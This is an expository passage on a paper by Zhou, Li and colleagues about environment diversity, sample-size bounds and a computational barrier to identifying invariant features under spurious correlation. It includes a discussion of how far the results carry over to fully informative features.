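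### How different the environments need to be

Even with environment labels, the training data may not vary enough to reveal which features are spurious. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this variation with a number γ. For each value of the invariant features, they calculate how much the average of each spurious feature differs between environments and take the largest difference. γ is the root mean square of these largest differences. Suppose the label is Y = C + noise, where the invariant feature C has variance 1, and the spurious feature is S = μY + noise. If μ is 0.5 in one environment and 1 in another, γ is 0.5.

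Their main results assume normally distributed data, a linear relation and spurious features that all follow the label in this way. Let d be the number of input dimensions, k the number of invariant ones and |E| the number of environments. Finding the invariant dimensions then takes about

n* = constant × k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

examples per environment. With fewer than half as many, every method has a large error on some problem of this kind. With more than twice as many, the best method has an expected squared error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(n|E|γ²). Multiplying n* by |E| gives the total number of examples, which does not depend on how many environments they come from. But halving γ quadruples it. A few very different hospitals can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

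If γ is zero in this model, all environments have the same distribution and every choice of features passes the invariance test. Even a large γ may not be enough, because it may come from one spurious feature while the others hardly change. The formula for n* requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 101 for 100 spurious dimensions.

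This condition also limits what we can conclude from the experiments. Zhou and colleagues usually used 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and 4 environments, but the theorem would require 17 environments. The results still follow the predicted pattern. As γ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant features among those selected rose from 20%, the share expected from random selection, to 100%.

On a version of Colored MNIST, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%. ERM's rose from 54% to 76%, so more varied data helped both methods. IRM was ahead even at γ = 0, where the environments contain no evidence about which feature is stable, so its penalty may help for reasons other than invariance. The tests on CelebA and Waterbirds are less relevant because their "high diversity" setting reduces the spurious correlation to zero, which should help any method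 whether or not the environments differ.

### A computational barrier

The sample-size formula assumes unlimited computing time. Zhou and colleagues also argue that the invariant features can be practically impossible to find even when the data are sufficient to identify them. Their argument is related to the *planted clique* problem, where the task is to find a hidden group of people who all know each other in a large network of otherwise random acquaintances. Checking every possible group would work but take far too long, and nobody knows a fast method when the group is small enough.

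The argument starts from a similar problem, in which the label depends on only one hidden combination of many features. Zhou and colleagues assume that exhaustive search can find this combination from a moderate number of examples but that no fast algorithm can. They add one spurious feature that equals the label times an environment-specific number, plus noise. The hidden combination is now the invariant feature, so any fast method that found it would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. Two environments are enough for the construction.

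The conclusion depends on that assumption, which Zhou and colleagues say does not follow from known results about planted cliques. They also show that a similar-looking problem is easy. If each feature's covariance with the label directly reveals its weight in the hidden combination, simple averages are enough to find that combination. They present the barrier as a worst case and make no claim about typical data sets. In small experiments, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Exhaustive search has to check only 4,845 sets to choose 4 features from 20, but more than 10⁴¹ to choose 20 from 1,000.

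### What carries over to fully informative features

The spurious features in these constructions follow the label, including its noise, so the results describe the partially informative case.

The impossibility at γ = 0 does not apply when S follows C instead of Y. In that case, ordinary linear regression on enough data gives S no weight, even with a single environment. The regression assumes that the features with nonzero weights are the invariant ones, and variation between environments is still useful for checking this.

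A large γ is also less informative about whether an invariance constraint will work. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating diversity by how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If a background is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 10% in another, its correlation with the label is 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second. These correlations are the same whether the background copies a noise-free shape or a noisy label, but a representation that keeps both the shape and the background passes the invariance test only when the shape is noise-free.

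Zhou and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fixing the number of invariant dimensions in advance. With one invariant feature, one spurious feature and normally distributed data, any single combination that gives S some weight predicts the label differently in different environments, even if S follows C, so only C passes the test. But this depends on the type of data. In the earlier two-weight example, the score with weights of 1 and 0.9 is also a single number, and it determines the label in every environment, so this mixture passes despite the limit on dimensions.

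The computational barrier, by contrast, probably does carry over. The difficulty is in finding the hidden combination, and the spurious feature that follows the label plays no part in it. One could replace that feature with a noisy copy of one of the original features, with a strength that differs between environments. The hidden combination would then be fully informative, because the original features add nothing about the label once the combination is known, and it would be just as hard to find. This could prevent anyone from confirming that a model predicts from the invariant features alone, though it would not necessarily prevent good predictions in the training environments.
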